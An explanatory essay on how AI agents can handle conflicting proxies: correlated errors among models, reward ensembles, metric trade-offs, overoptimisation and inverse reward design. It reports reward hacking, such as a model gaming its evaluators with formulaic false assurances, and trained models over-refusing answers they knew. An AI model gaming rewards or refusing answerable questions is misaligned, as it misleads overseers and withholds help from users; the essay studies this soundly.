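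**Mixing model families may help less than the correlations suggest.** Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a given false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

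Suppose both models are wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they accept the same false claim 4.2 per cent of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3 per cent. Halving both error rates at the original correlation reduces it to 2.0 per cent.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open models, using simple classifiers to infer from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models treated as true fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With a second type of classifier, that share was slightly higher for mixed pairs. Choosing a more accurate second model may therefore help more than choosing a more different one.

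**The effective number also may not show whether all the proxies fail on the same action**, because it depends only on the correlations between pairs. Take three proxies and four actions. If proxy 1 is wrong on actions 1 and 2, proxy 2 on actions 1 and 3, and proxy 3 on actions 1 and 4, then all three are wrong on action 1. If proxy 3 is instead wrong on actions 2 and 3, all three are never wrong on the same action. In both cases, each proxy is wrong twice and each pair is wrong together once, so the effective number is the same.

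*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and gives a real example. On a set of competition maths problems, all 67 models tested were wrong on 5.2 per cent of the problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. The observed figure comes from only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Training on a biased ensemble

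A natural response is to add more proxies. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the case where developers train a language model on the average of n reward models, assuming that each reward model is an independent result of the same training process. As n grows, the language model's true reward approaches what it would get if trained on the process's average reward model, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A hundred times as many reward models would therefore shrink the gap by a factor of about ten.

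The language model ends up as good as one trained on the true reward if the process is right on average. But if the process tends to overrate long answers, a huge ensemble will overrate them too, and more consistently than a small one.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026) ran into this problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a small language model on school maths problems without showing it the answers. Its reward depended on how likely an evaluator was to reply "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the model acted as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent. But when training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion.

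They then averaged the verdicts of the model in training and three other models from different developers. The reward became smoother, but the same collapse followed. The model had found patterns that most of the four evaluators accepted even when the solution was wrong. Mixing model families didn't prevent this, though the panel wasn't fully external because it included the model in training.

Proxies can also share the error of underrating good actions. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with other models as judges. Lenient judges rewarded many wrong answers, so the researchers raised the cut-offs until the judges accepted only 35 per cent of the untrained models' answers. One judge then rejected Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a 96 per cent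 chance of being correct and its cut-off was above 98 per cent.

The judges came from different labs but made similar mistakes about the capitals of former states. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer from the wider question set, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88 per cent of the time. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers about such capitals in the training questions. After training with that vote, the two models refused to name 85 and 95 per cent of the capitals of former states they had known before. When an answer key replaced the judges, the models refused to name at most 2 per cent.

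Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal the problem. In the runs with a single strict judge, the models had not forgotten the capitals they refused to name. When the researchers blocked the phrase "I don't know", the models named about nine in ten of those capitals correctly.

### Checks from outside the ensemble

An outside check can expose an error that the proxies share, but it has errors of its own. Suppose an agent's designer compares the proxies with a check whose error is e. The apparent error of proxy j is then c + uⱼ − e. Since e is the same for every proxy, it looks just like shared error. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the error variance of the average was 0.625, but it appeared to be about 1.63 when measured against a check with an error variance of 1.

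They solve this by using two checks. For each action, the designer multiplies the average score's apparent error under the first check by its apparent error under the second, then averages these products over many actions. If the checks' errors are unrelated to each other and to the proxies' errors, the checks' errors cancel out and leave the true variance. In the simulation, this method gave 0.623.

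The condition is hard to meet with learned checks. Afrin and Shihab found that the rank correlation between scores from two reward models of different families was 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the models tended to rank responses in opposite orders. Eisenstein and colleagues had a similar difficulty. A judge that had not seen their preference data detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model trained on that data.

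Even a perfect check needs enough cases to give a useful result. On the maths problems, Afrin and Shihab used the correct answers as one check and a reward model as the other. They tried to certify a limit on the loss from searching, but had only 80 pairs of solutions. The typical estimate of the error variance was 0.017, but the allowance for chance in such a small sample was about 0.61, so the certified limit was uninformative. They estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

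Logic can sometimes show that two models share an error, even if nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one had to be true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that accept both share an error.

The method gives only a minimum error rate. If two models both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the method misses the error. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37 per cent of the claims that both models accepted were false, but the contradictions proved only 2 to 11 per cent to be false. Training a proxy to be consistent can make errors harder to detect, because it removes the contradictions without necessarily removing the errors.

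In further training runs, Rentschler and Roberts had more success when they showed the evaluator the correct answers to a small share of the maths problems and left it to judge the rest alone. Accuracy remained stable throughout the long training run when the evaluator had answers for 10 per cent of the problems, and fell only slightly when it had answers for 1 per cent. The model had no indication of which solutions the evaluator would check against a correct answer, and the checked problems came from the same collection as the others.

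## Metrics that disagree because the goal has several parts

Proxies can also disagree when none of them is wrong. Someone who orders a translation wants it to convey the meaning of the original, which translation researchers call adequacy, and to read naturally, which they call fluency. One metric (a proxy that scores a system's output) may track adequacy and another fluency. If a translation of a German contract keeps every detail but follows the German phrasing too closely to read naturally, the first metric correctly gives it a high score and the second correctly gives it a low one.

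Training can hide this kind of conflict just as it hides a faulty proxy. A weak translation system can often improve its adequacy and fluency together, so both scores rise. Because training never forced a trade-off between them, the scores don't show how much fluency the user would give up for more adequacy.

### Would perfect measurement remove the conflict?

An agent can tell the two kinds of conflict apart by asking whether the metrics would still disagree if each perfectly measured the thing it stands for. If they would, the goal has several parts and the agent faces a trade-off; otherwise, the conflict came from measurement error. The baker's timer and her tap on the crust both stand for "cooked through", so perfect versions of them would agree. But if she wants a crisp crust and a moist crumb, ten more minutes in the oven may improve one and spoil the other, however accurately she measures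 them.

Careful expert judgements aren't perfect, but they are more accurate than automatic metrics. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, used translations in which experts had marked individual errors. They totalled each translation system's adequacy errors and fluency errors separately, then compared the systems in pairs. On five test sets, the system with better adequacy had worse fluency in 26 to 33 per cent of pairs. Some of those pairs may be near ties. Still, when adequacy and fluency rank two systems differently, a single score can match only one of the rankings, however accurate it is.

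A weakness of the test is that consistent measurements can look perfect. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared a language model's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. Across four aspects of quality, the model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Each panel's average was reliable, so random noise among the raters can't explain the gap.

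Both panels had the same instructions, and the crowdworkers' ratings depended on which article a summary came from and hardly at all on which system wrote it. The crowdworkers may not have been measuring the quality of the summaries in any useful sense, so the disagreement does not establish that the two panels valued different things. Narayanan does not identify the cause or claim that either panel is right. Removing noise does not resolve such a conflict, whether the goal has two parts or one panel is consistently measuring the wrong thing.

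### Dominance, weights and guardrails

Suppose an agent has four drafts of a translation and that all their scores are correct.

| Draft | Adequacy | Fluency | Score with 70% weight on adequacy | Score with 30% weight on adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Middle | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Free | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| Rushed | 4 | 3 | 3.7 | 3.3 |

One option dominates another if it is better on every metric. The other three drafts all dominate the rushed one, so the agent can discard it without knowing what the user cares about most. None of the remaining three dominates another. Dominance becomes rarer as the number of metrics grows. If five metrics were unrelated, one of two options would dominate the other only one time in 16.

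A weighted sum always produces a ranking, but the ranking depends on the weights. In the table, lowering the weight on adequacy from 70 to 30 per cent reverses the order of the first three drafts. The middle draft never wins, because the literal draft beats it when adequacy has more than 50 per cent of the weight, the free draft beats it when adequacy has less than 60 per cent, and these two ranges cover every possible weight.

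The agent could instead maximise one primary metric and treat the others as guardrails, which may not fall below a floor. If adequacy is the primary metric and fluency must be at least 5, the agent picks the middle draft. This prevents a very high score on one part from making up for a terrible score on another. Setting the floor still requires a judgement about the trade-off, because the agent would pick the literal draft with a floor of 4 and the free one with a floor of 7. A small measurement error near the floor can also change which draft it picks.

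Even in an unweighted sum, the part that varies most among the options has the most influence on their order. Shayegh and colleagues found that adequacy scores varied about three times as much as fluency scores across the systems in their test sets. When they ranked systems by total errors, the order matched the adequacy order on 96 per cent of pairs and the fluency order on 76 per cent. A metric that tracked adequacy would therefore have looked better than one that tracked fluency, partly because of which systems were compared.

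Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, turn this balance into an explicit setting. They define it as

β = variance of adequacy / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency),

and give the systems unequal weights so that β reaches a chosen value, while keeping those weights as even as possible. By the variances that Shayegh and colleagues report, β had drifted between roughly 0.7 and 0.9 from one test set to another without anyone choosing it.

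### Agreement depends on the range

Two metrics can agree well over a wide range of options and poorly over a narrow one, even if neither metric changes. Suppose each metric's score is the true quality plus an independent error. If quality varies with standard deviation s and the errors with standard deviation e, the correlation between the metrics is

s²/(s² + e²).

When e = 1, the correlation is 0.9 if s = 3 but only 0.2 if s = 0.5. An agent that has already discarded its bad options is in the second situation.

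An early study seemed to show that disagreement between summarisation metrics was specific to good outputs. Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, generated about 160,000 summaries of news articles, ranging from random to near the best possible score. He measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two metrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For a metric that counts shared word pairs and one that looks for the longest shared sequence of words, τ was 0.71 over the whole range. Among summaries that beat a standard baseline on at least one metric, it was −0.19, so the two metrics disagreed on more pairs than they agreed on.

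Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated Peyrard's work and found that metrics agree less when the summaries being compared span a narrow range of scores, whether those scores are high or low. They split the summaries into bottom, middle and top thirds by average score. For one pair of metrics, τ was 0.57 over all summaries but 0.09, 0.21 and 0.29 within the three thirds, with the lowest agreement among the worst summaries. Peyrard had also found that summaries better than a given one on every metric became rarer as scores rose. Bhandari and colleagues got the same decline when they replaced the scores with random numbers.

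In machine translation, too, metrics that matched human ratings well across all the systems in a 2019 competition sometimes had near-zero or negative correlations with ratings of the best four. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) showed in *Tangled up in BLEU* that this could happen in any small group of similar systems. They also found that a few very bad systems had inflated the overall correlations. Removing two of the 22 English–German systems lowered the correlation between human ratings and BLEU, then the standard metric, from 0.97 to 0.81. Another metric's correlation fell from 0.92 to −0.01, because it had identified the worst system but provided almost no information about the quality of the others.

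Studies of current language-model judges give mixed results. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four judges ranked models on legal tasks in almost the same order, with an average τ of 0.91, but they could still share an error. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, compared five judges with human votes on 4,000 pairs of answers from nine language models. Of the 36 possible pairs of models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ordered two differently from the human ranking, the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each ordered six differently, and GPT-6 Luna ordered 15 differently.

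The larger Claude models may prioritize different parts of a good answer than the voters do, or they may make more mistakes. Han and Kim point out that being closer to the voters doesn't make a judge more correct. Nine models are also too few to tell a systematic difference in the rankings from random error.

Disagreement over a narrow range is not always harmful. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that judges are inconsistent mostly on pairs that are close in rank, where a wrong choice barely affects the overall ranking. This is reassuring when the options are nearly equal in every respect, but when a goal has several parts, options can be close overall and still differ widely on each part. With 55 per cent of the weight on adequacy, the literal and free drafts differ by only 0.05 points overall, but a user who needs an exact contract would care a great deal which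 one the agent picked.

### Choosing among answers to one prompt

An agent that picks the best of several answers to a prompt compares answers within a narrow range of quality. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a GPT-5 judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Across all the answers, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores. But about three-quarters of the variation in the judge's scores, and four-fifths of the variation in the reference scores, was between prompts, which doesn't help an agent choose among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27, and the judge's choices achieved only 21 per cent of the improvement over random choice possible with perfect selection.

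The judge gave both answers the same score in 67 per cent of comparisons, and these ties were a large part of the problem. Landesberg gives the example of four answers worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, a random choice among them is worth about 0.74 on average, even though one is clearly best.

Asking the judge to compare two answers directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21 to 61 per cent on 7,000 pairs. However, the pairs included 500 easy ones, and the gains were less dependable in some tests with four answers. Much of the original conflict therefore came from how the judge reported its scores, a measurement problem that developers can reduce.

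Agreement with overall success can also fall because an agent has mastered one part of its goal. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, study tasks that require two things at once, such as a correct answer to a maths problem and the required answer format. Take a perfect format checker, and let q be the share of failed attempts that have the right format. The checker separates a random success from a random failure with probability

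1 − q/2,

counting ties as half. Before training, q was 0.16 on a set of school maths problems, so the checker scored 0.92. After training, nearly all the remaining failures had the right format, q was 0.96, and the same perfect checker scored 0.52, barely better than a coin toss.

A developer who saw only this fall might retrain or drop the checker, but a guardrail looks uninformative as long as the agent respects it. When Cieślak and Łubiński retrained checkers on overall success in a task with heart recordings, the checkers became worse at detecting the failures they were built for.

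### When more of each reward starts to hurt

Developers often train a language model on a composite reward, which adds up several reward models for different parts of quality. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* by training GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply. The other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of other automatic text measures in place of human ratings.

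When they trained on either reward alone, overoptimisation set in at a reward value they call the proxy point, after which the evaluation score fell. They then fitted a surface to the evaluation scores as a function of both rewards. It peaked at different values from the two separate proxy points. The rewards were correlated, so training for one also moved the other. A fall in the evaluation score that seems to come from too much of one reward may therefore come partly from too much of the other. In later training, targets taken from the joint peak worked better than the separate proxy points.

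A fixed weighted sum cannot stop the rewards at these points. Moskovitz and colleagues instead adjusted the weights during training. Their best version kept the language model as close as possible to its original behaviour while requiring each reward to reach its target. The weight on a reward rose when the reward was too low and fell, if necessary below zero, when it was too high. This gave better evaluation scores than fixed weights and held up better when training ran three times as long. A version that set only a minimum for each reward did slightly worse, perhaps because the intent reward kept rising past its proxy point. A version that set only a maximum did worse still, which they attribute to unstable training.

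These experiments used one dataset, two rewards and a model that is tiny by current standards, and finding the proxy points required access to the evaluation score. However, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the underlying problem, overoptimisation, as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

Composite rewards can involve both kinds of conflict. A safety reward and a helpfulness reward may conflict because refusing a request actually makes an answer safer and less useful. But past its proxy point, the safety reward may rise without the answers becoming safer. A floor or a weight addresses the trade-off, but only a better measurement or a ceiling addresses the second problem.

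### If there was never one goal

These cases may not have a single goal. "A good translation" may just be adequacy, fluency and whatever else a reader wants, in proportions nobody has fixed. Even the baker's "cooked through" could mean safe to eat or pleasant to chew. If so, there is no true overall score for a metric to get wrong, and whether a disagreement counts as an error or a trade-off depends on how finely someone divides the goal. Shayegh and Kazemi accept part of this argument. They stopped trying to remove bias from the balance between adequacy and fluency because the correct balance is unknown, and made the balance a choice instead.

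The distinction is still useful because it changes what an agent should ask. Option B in the running example scored 9, 9 and 2. If all three proxies stand for the same thing, the agent should ask whether the third one is working, and anyone able to inspect it can answer. If the third proxy measures a separate part of the goal, such as cost, the 2 may be accurate. The agent then needs to know whether the user would accept a 2 on cost in return for 9s elsewhere, which it can't learn by inspecting the proxy or taking more measurements. Without an answer, the agent can spread its belief over several possible trade-offs instead of assuming one.

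When the agent can't tell which case it is in, it makes sense to ask what the third proxy measures and whether its score is right before asking about the user's preferences. Otherwise, the user might turn down B, a good option, because of an incorrect score of 2.

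## Inferring the goal from proxies that conflict

An agent that spreads its belief over several goals needs a way to judge which are plausible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed one in 2017, called inverse reward design. A designer who writes a reward function, a rule for scoring what an agent does, usually checks it only in the situations she has in mind. The agent therefore treats the reward function as evidence of what she wanted in those situations, without assuming that it defines what she wants everywhere.

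Suppose the baker leaves her apprentice a note to take the loaves out when the crust is brown. If the apprentice knows she wrote it for plain dough, he has good reason to doubt it when he bakes sweet dough.

### A reward as evidence

Inverse reward design describes an agent's behaviour by its features, which are numbers such as the price of a flight or how many stops it makes. A reward function gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if an agent that follows it in the training environment does well by her true goal:

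P(w̃ | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β w\* · φ̃)

- w̃ is the set of weights the designer wrote, which is the proxy.
- w\* is the set of weights that would express her true goal.
- M is the training environment.
- φ̃ is the average feature totals that an agent produces when it pursues w̃ in M, so w\* · φ̃ is the true value of that behaviour.
- β is how skilled the agent assumes the designer to be. If β is zero, she picks a reward at random, and if it is very large, she nearly always picks one of the best.
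- The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

Bayes' rule turns this around. After the agent sees w̃, the probability of a candidate goal w is proportional to

P(w) exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the goal's prior probability, meaning its probability before the agent saw the reward. Z(w) is the total of the exponential term over all the rewards the designer could have written.

A simplified version of an example from *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) shows what an agent learns this way. Alice is writing a reward for an agent that buys plane tickets. Her training environment has two daytime flights, a nonstop flight for $7 and one with a stop for $6. She first tries a reward that counts only the price, and the agent buys the $6 flight. She then adds a $5 penalty for each stop, and the agent buys the nonstop flight she wanted. Suppose these are the only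 two rewards she could have written, β is 1, and the agent initially considers three goals equally likely.

| Candidate goal | Value of nonstop flight | Value of flight with a stop | Chance that Alice writes the stop penalty | Probability of the goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low price | −7 | −6 | 27% | 12% |
| Low price, few stops | −7 | −11 | 98% | 44% |
| Low price, few stops, no night flights ($3 penalty) | −7 | −11 | 98% | 44% |

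The agent now doubts that Alice cares only about price. But it can't tell the other two goals apart, because neither training flight was at night.

Suppose the agent then has to choose between a $5 night flight and a $7 day flight, both nonstop. An agent that took Alice's reward literally would buy the night flight. But if Alice dislikes night flights, that flight is as bad for her as an $8 day flight, so the $7 day flight is better.

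The night flight's average cost across the three goals is equivalent to $6.32, so an agent that maximises expected reward still buys it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had their agent compare options by their worst case among the plausible goals, which here favours the day flight.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid of cells that a robot crosses one at a time. The designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She would also want it to avoid lava, but she hasn't thought of it. Her training map is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test maps are 5 per cent lava. The researchers measured how often the robot entered a lava cell.

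In one version, the robot has two sensors that each classify cells as dirt, grass or target. During training, both are always right, so the designer could base her reward on either one and see the same behaviour. In the test, one sensor classifies lava as target and the other as grass.

A robot that takes the reward literally may drive into the lava if the reward relies on the sensor that mistakes lava for the target. A robot that infers the intended goal treats a reward with the same weights on the other sensor as equally likely, because it would have produced the same behaviour in training. It plans for the worse of the two rewards, so it heads for a cell that both sensors identify as the target. In the experiment, the inferring robot entered lava less often than the literal one. It also did better in a version where lava had its own feature and training had never tested that feature's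 weight.

The other two versions were more realistic, because the robot had no feature for lava or any other terrain, only 50 raw measurements per cell that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to give 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one of these versions, she fitted a linear reward directly to the measurements from 1,000 examples of the three terrains she knew. The results were similar to those in the simpler versions, and the inferring robot avoided the lava.

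In the other, she first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and attached the rewards to the labels. **Every method, including inverse reward design, did worse with these classifier features.** The classifier has no label for lava, so it must give each lava cell one of those three labels, and there is a fair chance that it labels at least one lava cell as the target. The inferring robot also had a harder problem, because it had to find a linear reward on the measurements that matched behaviour based on the labels, and work out how uncertain that reward was. Finding a matching reward is much easier when the designer's own reward is linear in the measurements.

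In the version with raw measurements, the designer supplied only one reward, so no second proxy could disagree with it. The robot was cautious because training had not established what measurements like those of lava were worth. For the same reason, an agent could be cautious about option C in the running example if C's features were unlike anything in training, even though all three proxies scored it 9.

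The agent still couldn't tell whether option C was worth 1 or 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it would avoid lava. If C had the same features as a good option from training, the method would give no warning.

### Why multiplying the evidence can fail

An agent may also have several rewards from different sources. The usual way to combine independent evidence is to multiply the likelihoods. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) did this with rewards that people had written separately for each training environment. They assumed that the rewards were independent given the true goal.

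They tested the method with 30 people on grid worlds and 60 on a simulated robot arm. On average, participants took 51.4 per cent less time with the method than when they wrote one reward for all the environments. In new environments, the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible behaviour was 69.8 per cent smaller. Participants saw the path they were supposed to produce, which made the task easier than real reward design. In further tests, the method helped most when each environment contained some, but not all, of the relevant features.

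Multiplication suited these rewards because each was roughly right for its own environment, but it can fail badly if a source is confidently wrong. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. An agent that learns from her words may be sure she wants toast, while one that learns from her choices may be sure she wants cake. At least one of these methods rests on a bad assumption. Alice may have said "toast" only to impress her friends, or she may eat cake in moments of weakness.

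When two confident sources conflict, every candidate goal is very unlikely according to at least one of them, so the product of the likelihoods is tiny for every goal. After the agent rescales this product so that the probabilities add to one, the agent can end up confident in a goal that neither source supports.

Option B from the running example, which scored 9, 9 and 2, shows how this happens. Suppose an agent treats each score as the true value plus independent bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying the three likelihoods then gives B a value of about 6.7, with a 95 per cent range of 5.5 to 7.8. That range excludes both of B's plausible values, 9 and 2, and would be just as narrow if all three proxies had scored B at 6.7.

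The agent could do better by allowing for the chance that some proxies are broken. If each one independently had a 10 per cent chance of giving a random score, the agent would be about 96 per cent confident that the true value is near 9. But this figure depends on the proxies failing independently. If a shared fault that gave the first two the same wrong score were as likely as the third failing alone, values near 9 and 2 would be about equally plausible.

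Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that a perfect model of such errors is very hard to get. They therefore have the agent fall back on a broader distribution over goals, which leaves open which source is right. The agent can then act on that distribution while it learns more.

### What the distribution should include

They want this distribution to meet four conditions:

- **It includes every goal that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other.** A fault may affect some features and not others, so each source could be right about a different part of the goal. If the sources differ on three features, this gives eight goals.
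- **It includes the trade-offs between those of the two sources.** Suppose Alice can fly for $1 in nine hours, $2 in five, $6 in two or $9 in one. One source implies that she cares mostly about price and the other that she cares mostly about time, so they choose the nine-hour and one-hour flights. The distribution should also include goals that favour the two flights in between.
- **It stays informative about what to do.** If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the goals in the distribution should too. The strongest version applies this to each feature separately. If both sources lead a robot to wash dishes with soap, so does every goal in the distribution, and the robot needn't ask about soap.
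- **It gives the two sources' behaviours similar weight.** Otherwise, a source that happens to use larger numbers could drown out the other.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), builds the distribution by mixing the behaviours that the two rewards produce:

1. Draw a random number b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of runs. In each one, the agent follows the first reward with probability b and the second otherwise.
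3. Find a single reward that explains the whole set of runs, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour.
4. Keep that reward, and repeat with a new b to build up a distribution.

An agent that follows any reward in this distribution produces average feature totals between those of the two original rewards. Since the true reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of the same features, the true value of the agent's behaviour also lies in between. If following one original reward has a true value of 4 and following the other has a true value of 9, following any reward from the distribution has a true value from 4 to 9.

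The method's worst-case guarantee is that the agent does no worse than it would by following the worse of the two sources. If both sources are bad, the result can be just as bad. The guarantee assumes that the agent follows a single reward from the distribution, using the same slightly random planner as in the simulations.

MIRD meets the last two conditions but not the first two. A variant, MIRD-IF, also simulates runs with goals that combine weights from both sources. The table compares both methods with two simpler ones.

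| Method | Includes mixed weights | Includes trade-offs in between | Informative when sources agree | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two rewards | No | No | If they agree on all behaviour | No |
| Multiply bell-curve likelihoods | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MIRD | No | No | Yes, for each feature | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Only if all the mixed goals agree too | Yes |

The first condition conflicts with the strong version of the third. If some features may be corrupted, the true goal may call for behaviour that neither source recommends, and a fully informative distribution excludes such goals.

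### Make the dough, then stop

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested these methods in a simulated kitchen. An agent can turn flour into dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast. It can also turn flour directly into pasta. It can't undo any of these steps.

Suppose one source rewards only cake and the other only toast. The agent should keep both possibilities open, so it needs to measure what each action would cost it in lost options. For an action a in situation s, the researchers define this loss as the average over the candidate goals of

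max(Q(s, wait) − Q(s, a), 0),

where Q is the most that the agent can still earn towards a goal after taking that action. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected value minus λ times this loss, where λ sets how much it cares about keeping its options open.

Suppose the agent has enough flour for one dish, thinks the two goals are equally likely, and earns one point for making the right dish. Let λ be 1, and let each step of delay reduce the value of a dish by 2 per cent.

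| Agent has | Action | Expected value | Lost options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flour | Make dough | 0.49 | 0 | **0.49** |
| Flour | Wait | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Flour | Make pasta | 0 | 0.96 | −0.96 |
| Dough | Make cake | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Dough | Make toast | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Dough | Wait | 0.49 | 0 | **0.49** |

The agent makes the dough, since both dishes need it, and then waits. Making either dish would rule out the other, and the penalty for waiting is only 0.01 per step. Waiting is useful only if the agent can find out what Alice wants, because otherwise it would wait forever.

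The agent subtracts the loss when it chooses each action. Some earlier methods instead built the penalty into the reward, where it counts against any plan that ends in an irreversible step, so an agent using one of them might never start on the dough.

A second test showed how the conditions conflict. One source gave 3 points for cake and none for toast, the other did the reverse, and both gave 1 point for pasta. Neither source would lead the agent to make pasta, but if both were wrong about the dish they favoured, cake and toast would be worth nothing and pasta would be best. MIRD-IF allowed for this possibility and kept the flour, whereas MIRD left it out and made the dough.

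Each choice is right if its assumption about the sources is true. Making dough helps with both cake and toast but uses up the flour that pasta needs, so it is a safe first step only if the agent has ruled out pasta. An agent therefore has to decide which goals are candidates before it acts on what they share.

Too much uncertainty can also stop an agent from doing something useful. In another test, both sources favoured making a second cake. The method that multiplied bell curves still left about a 22 per cent chance that cake had negative value, so the agent didn't make it. Agents using MIRD and MIRD-IF did. These two methods were also the least likely to let a large reward for toast overwhelm a smaller one for cake, though agents using them sometimes did nothing when they should have made dough. All these results come from one small simulated kitchen.

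### Where the assumptions fail

**The true goal may not be among the candidates.** Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only rewards that are weighted sums of features. They note that if Lavaland's terrain were described by its red, green and blue values, probably no such sum would match what the designer wanted, so every goal the agent considered would be wrong.

Even when the list contains the true goal, the agent's choice can depend on its prior. In the running example, B has a higher expected value than A if the chance that B is worth 9 is above 4/7. An agent that gives each proxy an equal chance of being right puts that chance at 2/3 and picks B, while an agent that gives each of the two explanations an equal chance puts it at 1/2 and picks A.

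**The designer may misunderstand the environment.** *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. If its supervisor has confused the switches, she will reward the wrong one, and no reward for pressing a switch is correct both in her understanding and in reality. A reward for reaching the safe state would avoid this problem, but people often reward the steps they expect to work as well as the outcome.

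The same researchers tested a simplified version of inverse reward design on small grids where the simulated user had some false beliefs, such as about where the obstacles were. In almost all cases, the simplified version violated at least one of the user's expectations about which states the robot would reach or avoid. It didn't calculate probabilities over goals, so the results don't show how well the full method would have done.

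**The proxy may fail even in training.** Inverse reward design assumes that the designer's reward produces near-optimal behaviour in the training environment. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) points out that this assumption is false in simulations like those Pan and colleagues used. In the traffic task, for example, an agent using inverse reward design would take the blocked on-ramp as evidence of what the designer wanted.

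Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead keep the designer's reward and learn a correction to it. They collect preferences between the behaviour it produces and that of a reference policy, and use these mainly to lower the reward for steps it overrated. With simulated preferences, this needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

**Designers may make the same mistake repeatedly.** The formula for inverse reward design treats errors as random, but a designer who forgets about night flights once may forget about them every time. In the flight example, Alice's stop penalty made "low price, few stops" about 3.7 times as likely relative to "low price". If she wrote the same reward for ten similar sets of flights, an agent that multiplied the likelihoods would put the odds at about 400,000 to one. But if one misunderstanding caused all ten choices, they would share an error and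 together provide little more evidence than a single choice.

**The calculation may take too much computation.** To find Z exactly, the agent would have to solve a separate planning problem for every reward the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One uses a random sample of rewards. The other treats the behaviour that the proxy produces in training as if the designer had demonstrated it herself, with β as the number of demonstrations. Both still involve planning, which the researchers describe as a bottleneck.

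### How far the approach has scaled

Mindermann and colleagues worked with up to a million candidate goals in a flight-shopping task and a ten-by-ten grid. They found that ordinary inverse reward design often left too much uncertainty about the goal for an agent to do well in new environments, because it used only information about which behaviour was best in training. Asking simulated users to choose from small sets of rewards worked better.

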